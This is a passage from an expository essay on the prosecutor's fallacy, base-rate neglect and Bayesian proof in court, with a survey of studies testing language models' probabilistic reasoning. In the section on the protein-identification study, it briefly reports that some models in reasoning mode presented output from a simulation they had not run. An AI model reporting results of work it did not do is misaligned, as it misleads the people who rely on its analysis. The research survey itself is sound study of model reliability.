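Bozza and colleagues recommend this check, called sensitivity analysis, for verdicts in general. An appeal court could then ask whether the range of priors was reasonable and whether the verdict held throughout it. They are too optimistic when they say that the DNA evidence in many paternity cases would establish paternity even from prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000. In *Boyd*, those odds would leave the probability of paternity at about 0.1%. The check is still useful when the verdict changes within the range, because it shows that the case depends on the prior, which the scientific evidence cannot settle.

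### Whether people ignore base rates

The best-known evidence that people neglect base rates comes from the cab problem, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests in similar conditions show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants are asked to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

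In 1,000 such accidents, Blue cabs would cause 150, and the witness would call 120 of these Blue. Green cabs would cause 850, and the witness would mistakenly call 170 of these Blue. The cab is therefore Blue in 120 of the 290 cases in which the witness says so, or 41%. Tversky and Kahneman's participants most often answered 80%. They may have ignored the fleet sizes and started at even odds, or they may have transposed the conditional, since 80% is the probability that the witness says "Blue" if the cab is Blue. Researchers now also give language models the usual version of the problem, which cannot be used to tell the two errors apart.

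Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. In his reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates, but how much depends on the task's structure and how people picture the task. A variant of the cab problem supports his argument. When Tversky and Kahneman made the companies equal in size but said that Green cabs caused 85% of accidents, the median answer fell to 60%, although the arithmetic had not changed. People seem to give a base rate more weight when they can see why it would affect the outcome. In Thompson and Schumann's problem about the robber's hair, students even made the opposite error and stayed too close to their priors.

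Koehler also objected that few real tasks fit the simple model researchers use to mark answers wrong. In the original cab problem, 15% of the cabs are Blue, but Blue drivers might work more nights or have more accidents, so someone who doubts that 15% is the right prior has not necessarily reasoned badly. Among the replies published alongside his article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996) faulted him for not distinguishing clearly enough between cases where a base rate must be taken as the probability and cases where it merely may be. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) found his critique persuasive on the whole but defended laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. The cab problem shows that people can give a relevant base rate almost no weight, but not that they usually do.

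Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, tested whether presenting statistics differently helps people with legal training. They gave 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany two realistic rape case files. In each, an expert reported a DNA profile found in one person in a million, along with the laboratory's false-positive rate. Each participant read one file with the statistics as probabilities and the other with them as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single population, such as "2 in 20,000 people". Like the count of 1,000 accidents above, natural frequencies preserve the base rate because the groups have not been rescaled to the same size.

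Students and jurists estimated the probability that a person the laboratory reports as a match really has the profile, and the probability that this person is the source. When the information was given as probabilities, only one student and a few of the jurists found the right answers. When it was given as natural frequencies, about 40 to 50% of the students and 70 to 75% of the jurists did. Between 50% and 60% of the answers in the probability format came from subtracting the frequency of the profile from 100%, which gives a figure such as 99.999%. Bonuses for correct answers made no difference.

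In every condition, participants who read probabilities also convicted 1.5 to 2 times as often as those who read natural frequencies. But they convicted a suspect whom the victim had identified before the DNA test (53%) about as often as one found through a database (48%), and the difference could be chance. The prior should have been much higher for the identified suspect, even though the victim was not entirely sure.

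Natural frequencies help partly because some of the calculation is already done, but using them also means assuming a pool of suspects. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a population of 10 million, in which ten people share a profile and laboratory errors could produce another 30,000 apparent matches. A person reported as a match then has a 10 in 30,010 chance of having the profile, but only if there is no other evidence and all 10 million people are equally plausible suspects.

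Even without a full set of counts, the wording of a match statistic can change the pool of possible sources that people imagine. Times Higher Education reports another experiment by Koehler, in which 56% of mock jurors thought a defendant was 99% likely to be the source when the statistic described his own chance of matching by coincidence. Only 10% thought so when the wording drew attention to other people who would match. Lindsey and colleagues describe related work in which jurors heard that one in a thousand people in Houston would match, and more than a third became 99% certain that the suspect was not the source. That conclusion would be right in a city that large if the match were the only evidence, but badly wrong if the rest of the case was strong.

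### Bayes' rule before a jury

In *Regina v Adams*, an English rape case, the defence asked jurors to set a prior and work through the whole case with Bayes' rule. Denis Adams (a different man from the Adams in *Doheny*) lived locally and matched the DNA. The prosecution put the match probability at 1 in 200 million, while the defence said it could be 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million. Most of the other evidence favoured Adams. The Open University notes that the victim had described a man of 20 to 25, that Adams was 37, and that she did not pick him out of a line-up. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi.

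Aitken and Taroni report figures that illustrated the method. The prior odds were 1 to 200,000. The victim's failure to identify Adams was nine times more probable if he was innocent, and the alibi twice as probable. If those two items are independent, they divide the odds of guilt by 18:

| Match probability | Odds after the DNA | Odds after all the evidence | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
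| 1 in 200 million | 1,000 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 100 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 10 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

On these figures, the outcome depended on whose match probability the jury accepted. The jury convicted Adams, but in April 1996 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal because, according to Times Higher Education, the trial judge had summed up the Bayesian evidence incorrectly. The court added that jurors should never have heard this evidence, although nobody had argued that point and the remark did not bind other courts. A second jury also heard about the method and convicted. In 1997 the court dismissed a further appeal and called such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment".

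The court gave several reasons. It said that weighing evidence is the jury's job, and that jurors do this with common sense and knowledge of the world, not a formula. It considered it artificial to put a percentage on one item of evidence in isolation. Two jurors might agree on how strong an item is and still choose different numbers, and an average of those numbers would represent neither juror's view. The court also said the mathematics would distract jurors from the real questions.

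Disagreement among jurors is a weaker objection to using numbers than it looks, because jurors disagree about the strength of evidence anyway, and numbers at least make the disagreement visible. Jurors also don't need to average their figures, since they can check whether each juror's figures lead to the same verdict. Bozza and colleagues argue that an unstated subjective judgment is the greater danger, because nobody can challenge it.

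The worry about confusion has better support, because few of Lindsey and colleagues' participants could combine probabilities correctly. But those participants were using their own judgment, without instruction in Bayes' rule, and many of them arrived at 99.999%. The experiment gives no reason to think that people interpret a match statistic better with common sense than with the formula. Software could do the multiplication, for instance with a Bayesian network (a diagram that links hypotheses and evidence by probabilities), but jurors would still have to supply and understand the inputs.

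The Court of Appeal soon endorsed something close to natural frequencies. In *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, it recommended that judges tell jurors that perhaps four or five men in the area could have left the stain, that the defendant is one of them, and that they must decide on all the evidence whether he left it. This gives jurors the base rate without asking them to calculate. The choice of area then matters, because a larger area contains more matching men.

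Judges sitting alone may be better able to use the mathematics, since they usually give written reasons that an appeal court can examine. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) see little risk in judges using the laws of probability, especially to explain a finding of fact, but they do not think those laws should define how judges find facts.

### What the presumption of innocence requires

In *State v. Skipper*, the Supreme Court of Connecticut held that Bayes' rule conflicts with the presumption of innocence because it requires the fact-finder to assume a prior probability of guilt. The two would conflict if the presumption meant a prior of zero, but then no evidence could justify a conviction, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

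*On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) proves more generally that, for any juror who would acquit after hearing no testimony but convict after hearing some possible body of testimony, a Bayesian with a suitable prior and threshold for conviction would make the same decisions. The presumption of innocence is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule, but the result does not establish which prior to choose.

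Even odds are a poor reading of the presumption of innocence, because starting from them gives practically the same answer as the prosecutor's fallacy. The American judge Richard Posner nevertheless proposed them as the starting point for an unbiased fact-finder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the prior in a criminal case should be extremely low, but that nobody can say how low. The exact value matters because, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives a posterior probability of 91%, while a prior of 1 in a million gives 1%.

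*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) derives the threshold for conviction from how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If it is s times as bad, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds s/(s + 1). If s is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A match with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 could raise the probability of guilt above this threshold on its own only if there were fewer than 1,000 other possible suspects, and only if leaving the trace proved guilt.

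The presumption of innocence also forbids some priors that statistics might support. About 90% of Dutch criminal trials end in conviction. A judge who used that as the prior would start at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of guilt, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of little more than 2 would raise the probability of guilt to 95%. The judge would then be relying more on the prosecution's decision to bring the case than on the evidence.

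For this reason, *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, the abstract of a University of Cambridge talk, holds that the prior must rest at least partly on legal and moral grounds. It also presents two objections to setting the prior by counting suspects. Courts may not know enough to settle the size of the pool, and pools differ between cases, so defendants would start on unequal terms. The second objection is partly about when the calculation accounts for opportunity. A court could start every defendant at one in the population of the world, then treat opportunity as evidence, and reach the same posterior as if it had started with the smaller pool. The first objection is harder to answer. *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, by van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, compares priors based on population, opportunity and a legal norm, and notes that no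 method is generally accepted.

*Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* avoids the need for a single correct prior by proposing that a fact-finder acquit if at least one reasonable prior would leave enough doubt. This makes sensitivity analysis part of the standard of proof. It also gives the defendant the benefit of uncertainty about the prior, which fits the purpose of the presumption of innocence better than any particular number does.

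### When a high base rate is not enough

In civil cases, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more probable than not, but courts have resisted finding people liable on a base rate alone. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (Guerra-Pujol, 2014) recounts the case behind the standard example. At about one in the morning in February 1941, an oncoming bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, made Betty Smith swerve into a parked car. She did not see whose bus it was. The defendant, Rapid Transit, had the only licence to run a bus route on that street, and its timetable listed buses at 12:45 and 1:15. The state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim but ruled that this was not enough, because a private or chartered bus could have been responsible.

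The legal scholar Laurence Tribe turned the case into a thought experiment in 1971. A negligently driven blue bus hits someone, and the only evidence of ownership is that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case is similar. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and no record shows who did. The organisers sue one spectator, who has a 50.1% chance of not having paid. If that is enough for liability, the organisers could win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

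One explanation is that the lack of other evidence is suspicious. A claimant who offers only market shares may have failed to look for a witness or a repair record, or may have found one that did not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could account for the bus case but not the gatecrasher case, where no better evidence exists. Another explanation concerns incentives. If market share determined liability, the largest bus company would pay for its competitors' accidents as well as its own. At the rodeo, buying a ticket would not protect a spectator from liability.

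Some probabilists say that such evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The organisers could present the same attendance figures against a spectator whether or not that person had paid, so the figures set a prior that nothing in the case changes. On this view, a court should require both a high posterior and evidence that favours the claim. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman replies that on plausible assumptions the ratio is well above 1. Other philosophers, including Sarah Moss, argue that a verdict requires knowledge, which a bare statistic cannot provide.

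A bolder reply is that the intuition is wrong. Guerra-Pujol points out that an eyewitness who named Rapid Transit could also have been mistaken, so testimony is probabilistic too. If a court would accept a witness who is right 80% of the time, it needs a reason to reject a market share of 80%. This reply is somewhat persuasive because eyewitnesses often err, but it does not remove the problem of incentives, and accepting it would mean accepting judgments against all thousand spectators. American appeal courts have upheld convictions based only on a cold DNA hit, which also relies heavily on statistics. But a DNA match distinguishes the defendant from almost everyone else, whereas the attendance figures apply equally to everyone at the rodeo.

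A court can reject the claim against the bus company for insufficient proof while accepting that the bus probably belonged to the company. A verdict of "not liable" is therefore compatible with weighing the base rate correctly, so anyone testing a person or a language model for base-rate neglect has to ask for a probability.

The law sometimes forbids a fact-finder to use a base rate, as the presumption of innocence does with the conviction rate. The relevant probability is then the one the permitted evidence supports, so leaving out the forbidden figure is not an error. But the fact-finder still needs a prior. A judge who sets aside the 90% conviction rate and starts from even odds without thinking has obeyed the exclusion but still neglected a base rate, because the court may usually consider how many other people could have committed the crime.

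## Whether language models invert probabilities or ignore base rates

A question that asks for a probability is most informative when each possible error leads to a different number. Many of the best-known problems don't meet this condition, so a wrong answer shows that the model made an error but not which one.

### One question, four answers

Suppose other evidence gives a 10% chance that a warehouse worker committed a burglary, and police then find red clay on the worker's boots. The chance of finding clay is 50% if the worker is guilty and 20% if not. Out of 100 such workers, 10 would be guilty, and 5 of those would have clay on their boots. Of the 90 innocent workers, 18 would also have it. The probability of guilt given the clay is therefore 5 in 23, or about 22%.

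Anyone who reports the probability of the clay given guilt as the probability of guilt answers 50%. This is also an inversion, but of a different conditional from the one in the prosecutor's fallacy, which takes the 20% probability of the clay given innocence as the probability of innocence and so gives 80% for guilt. Anyone who neglects the prior starts from even odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio of 2.5 and gets 71%. Cuellar presents the 80% calculation as the old description of the prosecutor's fallacy. Her newer description, in which the prior odds equal 1, would instead give 71%.

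| Problem | Correct answer | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Prior neglected | Prosecutor's fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay on 50% of guilty and 20% of innocent workers | 22% | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| Clay on 20% of both | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| DNA match in the bloodstain example | 67% | 100% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Cab problem | 41% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If clay is equally common on the boots of guilty and innocent people, finding it should leave the probability of guilt at 10%. The prosecutor's fallacy still gives 80%, because it ignores how likely guilty people are to have clay on their boots.

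In a standard DNA problem, a match is practically certain if the suspect is the source. If the random match probability is m, neglecting the prior gives a probability of 1/(1 + m) that the suspect is the source, and the prosecutor's fallacy gives 1 − m. When m is one in a million, these answers differ by about one part in a trillion, which makes the two errors hard to tell apart. They are even harder to distinguish in the cab problem, where neglecting the prior, committing the prosecutor's fallacy and reporting the witness's accuracy as the answer all give 80%.

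Even the clay question can leave the cause of a wrong answer unclear. An answer of 50% might be an inversion, a prior that got too little weight, or a way of saying "I don't know". Changing the prior helps narrow down the cause. If the prior rises from 10% to 40%, the correct answer rises from 22% to 62.5%, but the other three answers in the table don't change.

### Famous problems and memory

The first tests of language models used classic problems from psychology. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3 gave a roughly correct answer to the cab problem. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) asked chatbots about the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. ChatGPT 3.5 solved the problem with Bayes' rule in March but got it wrong in August, while Google's Bard got it wrong in March and solved it in August. *Incoherent Probability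 Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reported that models' probability judgments often contradicted one another, and that they departed from the rules of probability in ways similar to people's.

A correct answer to the cab problem is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model may have seen the problem and its solution many times in training. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested for this by disguising classic puzzles. They ran every problem four times on models from eight companies, each with and without reasoning mode. The models averaged 96% on 50 exercises from a university textbook. On 20 problems chosen or written to mislead intuition, they averaged 59%, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 in reasoning mode, scored 84%. Most models solved the famous paradoxes almost perfectly in their original wording, but performance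 fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers changed the story and kept the mathematical structure.

Some of that drop may occur because the new stories are harder to follow. But the stronger models sometimes identified the original puzzle despite the new story, which would make the drop an underestimate of how much their results depend on memorisation.

An altered version of the Monty Hall problem shows how memory can also mislead a model. In the classic problem, a contestant who wants a car picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it, and the contestant does best to switch to the remaining door. In the altered version, one door hides a car and two hide sheep, and the contestant wants the one sheep that is valuable. The host knows where the car is but cannot tell the sheep apart, so he chooses at random among the unpicked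 doors that hide sheep. He reveals the ordinary sheep. This was certain to happen if the contestant had picked the valuable sheep, but had a probability of one half if the contestant had picked the car. The likelihood ratio of 2 favours the contestant's own door, and staying wins two times in three. Several models said to switch. A model could make the same mistake with a legal case that resembles a textbook example but differs in one important fact.

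Avena and colleagues also added a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's own opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% in relative terms when the prompt gave only the answer, by 7% when it included a fallacious argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the argument came from another model's mistaken solution. Reasoning mode gave no clear protection. This matters for legal work because a case file may present a barrister's or an expert's misreading of the statistics as fact.

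### When the prompt supplies every number

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) avoided the problem of memorised answers by having models identify proteins in worlds invented for the study. The prompt gave a prior probability for each of eight protein classes and specified exactly how each class would behave in six possible experiments. The model chose an experiment, saw the result and revised its probabilities, up to six times. Filbry and colleagues compared these probabilities with the exact posterior.

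Without reasoning mode, all five models in this test strayed far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the right class but were too sure of it or not sure enough, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing. These averages measure how far the models were from the right answer, but don't show whether they neglected the prior, inverted the probabilities or got the arithmetic wrong.

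Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and with it switched on they came very close to the correct posterior however many results they had seen. In their working, they set up the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly, and the remaining errors were numerical slips. These were fairly small models that anyone can download, so the finding does not depend on the most powerful systems.

A harder version had no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the sensible approach was to estimate them by simulation. Models in reasoning mode identified this approach but could not run a simulation, and some reported the output of one anyway. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave poor estimates under these conditions, but when Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right posterior. Readers of a model's statistical analysis therefore need to know whether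 the model ran the calculation it describes.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of the newest models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a similar task. In some items, an inspection log listed a faulty machine's symptoms, and the prompt gave how often each of three causes would produce them. The model had to get from the probability of the symptoms given a cause to the probability of a cause given the symptoms, which is the step that the prosecutor's fallacy gets wrong. When the prompt stated every number, every model solved such problems essentially exactly, though most of the models were given only five fault logs of this kind.

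Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a set of past cases with known outcomes and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. Each case had up to five yes-or-no features. With no features, the model had only the base rate in the past cases to go on. In reasoning mode, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors with zero or one feature. With three or five features, errors appeared, mostly in the probabilities. Some of this may be due to a misunderstanding of the task, because the correct answers assumed that only the number of features present mattered, which the prompt did not say. The errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers by which particular features were present.

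Sun and colleagues also asked the models to choose an action when one of the two possible mistakes was worse than the other. This resembles Günther's threshold for conviction, which depends on how bad each kind of wrong verdict is. GPT-5.5 without reasoning mode often chose actions that did not fit its own probabilities. Even when the prompt gave it the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, though it did so reliably at medium reasoning effort. A model can therefore get the probability of guilt right and still recommend the wrong verdict.

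Natural frequencies help people with such problems, and Araya (2025) tested them on three models from early 2025 in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*. In a children's puzzle, a girl hides a card, 90% of the time next to a cat. The cat says the card isn't next to it. It lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time otherwise. In 100 rounds, the cat would say this 27 times and be lying in 18 of them, so the card is probably next to the cat.

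Without a hint, OpenAI's o3-mini said that the cat was unlikely to be lying and chose the wrong place. People make the same mistake when they hear that a laboratory rarely errs and conclude that a particular match must be right. Gemini Flash 2.0 was right once and wrong once, and DeepSeek R1 was right. When the prompt recommended natural frequencies, all three models chose the right place, but only o3-mini calculated correctly. Gemini's argument was faulty, and DeepSeek switched between counts and percentages and ended on a wrong figure of 50%. Araya ran each prompt only once or twice, so the improvement could be luck. Current models in reasoning mode already handle explicit probabilities well, so natural frequencies may help the person checking the working more than they help the model.

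### Answers that agree with one another

Several studies test whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability. For example, the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one. People often break this rule, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged, before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. For each person, the researchers told GPT-5 to answer the same 78 questions as someone of the same age, sex, education and home state, and to give first impressions.

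| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" judgments higher than one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Either" judgments lower than one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap between 100% and the two candidates' chances in a state, added together | 25 points | 0.004 points |

The last row overstates GPT-5's consistency, because Imannezhad and colleagues let it see its seven most recent answers, to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 gave Biden's chance in Ohio, it could look up its answer about Trump and subtract that from 100%. Filbry and colleagues found that seeing earlier questions and answers makes a large difference. They asked models for sets of related forecasts and checked whether a gambler could use the answers to make a guaranteed profit, which is possible only if the answers break the rules of probability. A guaranteed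 profit was possible in more than half of the 30 sets for nearly every model and rule they tried when each question came in a separate chat. When all the questions came in one chat, it was possible in only 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in a single set for Google's smaller Gemma 4.

The rate of conjunction errors depends on the questions as well as the model. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no such errors on 50 English items, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made them on 5% and Mistral Large on 10%.

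Coherence of this kind does not rule out the prosecutor's fallacy. In the clay example, someone who commits the fallacy says the worker is 80% likely to be guilty and 20% likely to be innocent. Those figures add up to 100%, so they would pass the test that GPT-5 passed almost perfectly.

The law of total probability is a better check. Under this law, an overall probability must equal the average of the probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. In the clay example, 23 out of 100 workers have clay on their boots. If 80% of them were guilty, there would be more than 18 guilty workers, but the example started with 10. Answers of 71% and 50% also fail, because they imply more than 16 and more than 11 guilty workers. The correct answer of 22% gives 5 guilty workers with clay on their boots, and the other 5 have clean boots.

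Potash used this law to test models, but not on questions like the clay one. Each item asked for the probability of an event, such as a reported claim being true. It also asked, in separate calls so the model couldn't see its earlier answers, for the probability of a hidden condition, such as the source being careful, and for the probability of the event if that condition held and if it didn't. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

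Other models did worse, mainly where the evidence was verbal and the reasoning had several steps. In one family of items, a claim was true only if several linked statements were all true, and the prompt used words such as "usually" to describe how reliable the sources were. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The average gap on these items was 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap of 0.80 is, for example, the difference between 50% and 69%. On fault logs that also used words in place of numbers, the same two models had gaps of only about 0.1, so turning words into numbers is not the main difficulty.

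Longer reasoning did not make models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (fragments of text) per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and contradicted itself more. For every model, the answers least consistent with its other answers also tended to be furthest from the truth.

The base rates that models supply from their own knowledge can be inconsistent. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (July 2026), Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues split a population into finer and finer groups, asked models for an estimate in each group, then combined the estimates and compared the totals. If a model's estimates for men and women average out to 30%, for instance, its estimate for everyone should also be 30%. The paper reports widespread violations of this rule across subject areas and leading models. Someone who asks a model how common a trait is among potential suspects could therefore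 get a different prior depending on how the question divides the population.

### When the base rate is missing

Case files rarely state a prior. A file might report that half of all burglars at the site would have clay on their boots, as would a fifth of innocent workers, but not how many people could have committed the burglary. The correct response is to say that the probability of guilt depends on the missing figure, or to estimate that figure from the rest of the file and label it as an estimate. A model that can apply Bayes' rule perfectly may still fail to detect that the prior is missing.

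Talboy and Fuller came close to testing whether models invert probabilities or ignore base rates in August 2023, when they removed all the numbers from the mammogram question and still asked for a numerical answer. Bard gave 80%, which in the numbered version was the probability of a positive test given cancer. The two GPT models gave 10%, which Talboy and Fuller identify as the rate of cancer in the population. On that reading, Bard inverted the conditional probability and the GPT models ignored the test result.

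That reading is uncertain. The prompt contained no numbers, so the models must have got these figures elsewhere, possibly from their memory of the famous question. The figures are also inconsistent. Talboy and Fuller give the correct answer as 7.7%, but with a cancer rate of 10% and a test that detects 80% of cancers, the probability of cancer after a positive result is at least 8%, even if every healthy woman also tests positive. The 10% is probably a slip, since the usual version of the question has a cancer rate of 1%.

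Talboy and Fuller described a shy man called Steve in terms that fit the stereotype of a librarian and asked models how likely he was to have each of five occupations. All the models favoured librarian. Talboy and Fuller marked this wrong, reasoning that without further information Steve was equally likely to have any of the five. But some occupations employ many more people than others, so their answer key itself neglects base rates. A model that noticed the missing base rate and looked up employment figures would also have been marked wrong.

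*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes the standard test of the conjunction fallacy under the heading "base rate neglect". The question is whether Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second description can't be more probable than the first, whatever the base rates are, so a right answer doesn't show that a model uses base rates.

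A model may also treat using base rates about groups of people as prejudice. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, studied this in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. They told the models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital and that one was a doctor and the other a nurse. The median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was about 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude. They then told the models that one of the two had performed surgery, and the models raised the probability that this person was the doctor to nearly 100%.

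In another experiment, the models first answered similar questions about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1. People who had done the same tasks gave median ratings of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call the models' ratings hypocrisy, since the models had just used base rates about men and women in their own answers.

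The models' own figures weaken that charge. In at least 99% of trials in the hospital experiment, they gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, whether man or woman, and Person X is wrong. The same assumption makes the hospital question a poor test of base-rate use. Conclusive evidence raises any prior above zero to 100%, so a model that ignored the prior would give the same answer as one that used it.

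The stronger evidence comes from a pilot study about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. Many people who are not construction workers have poured concrete, so the base rate should still matter after the evidence is considered. Both models again rated Person X well below the middle of the scale, while people were more lenient than they had been about doctors. But the models did not calculate any probabilities in that study, so it shows that they disapproved of using base rates but not that they contradicted themselves. A newer model with the same tendency might object when an expert uses a population frequency that the court is entitled to consider.

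### How models read p-values

Scientific evidence often reaches a court as a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Someone who reads a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that there is no effect inverts the conditional probability, as in the prosecutor's fallacy.

Trained people regularly misread p-values. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) recounts a 2002 study in which Haller and Krauss showed German psychologists a result with a p-value of 0.01 and six false statements about what it meant. None of the 44 students rejected all six statements. Only 4 of the 39 lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics rejected them all, as did only 6 of the 30 people who taught it.

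McShane and colleagues tested language models for a different mistake, treating the conventional p-value threshold of 0.05 as the line between an effect and no effect. In one of their questions, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model had to say which drug would give a new patient the better chance of recovery. The researchers varied the p-value and ran each version 100 times. The table shows how often three of the models chose drug A.

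| | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 |

The evidence is almost the same in both columns. If nothing favoured either drug beforehand, the probability that drug A is better is 1 minus half the p-value, or 97.55% in the first column and 97.45% in the second. The models that did not choose drug A mostly answered that nobody could tell. That answer might be defensible, but not if models give it only when the p-value is above 0.05.

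Adding the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values to the prompt did not help. Under these principles, a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, and researchers should not rely on a threshold. With the principles in the prompt, ChatGPT 4o chose drug A in only 3 of 100 trials when the p-value was 0.051. o3-mini, a reasoning model, also made the error.

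These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the experiment does not test whether they invert probabilities. A model could choose drug A every time and still describe the p-value as the probability that the drugs are equally good. But the threshold error could do harm in court by itself. The recalculated figures in Lucia de Berk's case, 1 in 45 and 1 in 9, fall on opposite sides of the 1-in-20 significance threshold. A model that relies on that threshold would treat 1 in 45 as proof that something had happened on the wards and dismiss 1 in 9, though neither figure could settle the question.

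### The prosecutor's fallacy in legal wording

Searches of arXiv, the preprint server that carries most of this research, found no study testing whether language models commit the prosecutor's fallacy when given a legal case. One may have appeared elsewhere.

The closest evidence comes from Potash's fault logs and the protein experiment. They are good evidence that current models, including fairly small ones in reasoning mode, can work out the probability of a hypothesis from the probability of the evidence. But in both cases the model was given the prior, or the data for it, and was asked directly for a probability. In the courtroom examples, nobody set the speaker a probability problem. The lawyers and the judge in *Keir* inverted the expert's sentence while restating it for the jury, and the AI-generated case note on that appeal made the same inversion in its summary.

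Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, give a reason to test that situation separately. They examined the probabilities implied by models' continuations of texts that contained the information needed to get those probabilities right. The continuations often departed from the correct probabilities, and irrelevant earlier events could affect them. Multiple-choice questions did not detect these errors. A model could therefore answer the clay question correctly and still write "a one in a million chance that he is innocent" in a summary.

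People approve transposed sentences more often than they produce them, so a direct test would need to ask models to summarise an expert's correct sentence and review a judge's transposed one, as well as to give a probability. It would also need versions of the case with the prior stated, implied and missing. The transposed sentence should be false on any reading, unlike the "random person" statement in Thompson and Newman's study, which a careful model could defend.

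## Combining items of evidence that depend on one another

Earlier examples combined items of evidence, such as the DNA and the witness description in the bloodstain case, by multiplying their likelihood ratios. This works only if the items are independent given each hypothesis, and evidence in real cases often isn't. Witnesses talk to one another, and one pathologist may supply several of the medical findings.

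### The rule for two items

If a hypothesis H is true, the probability of seeing two items of evidence is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

The same holds if H is false. Dividing one line by the other gives the rule for combining evidence:

likelihood ratio of both items = ratio of the first × ratio of the second given the first

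This rule always holds, and either item can come first. With three items, the ratio for the third is conditional on the other two. In the earlier example of a second laboratory repeating the bloodstain test, the second match has a ratio of 1 given the first.

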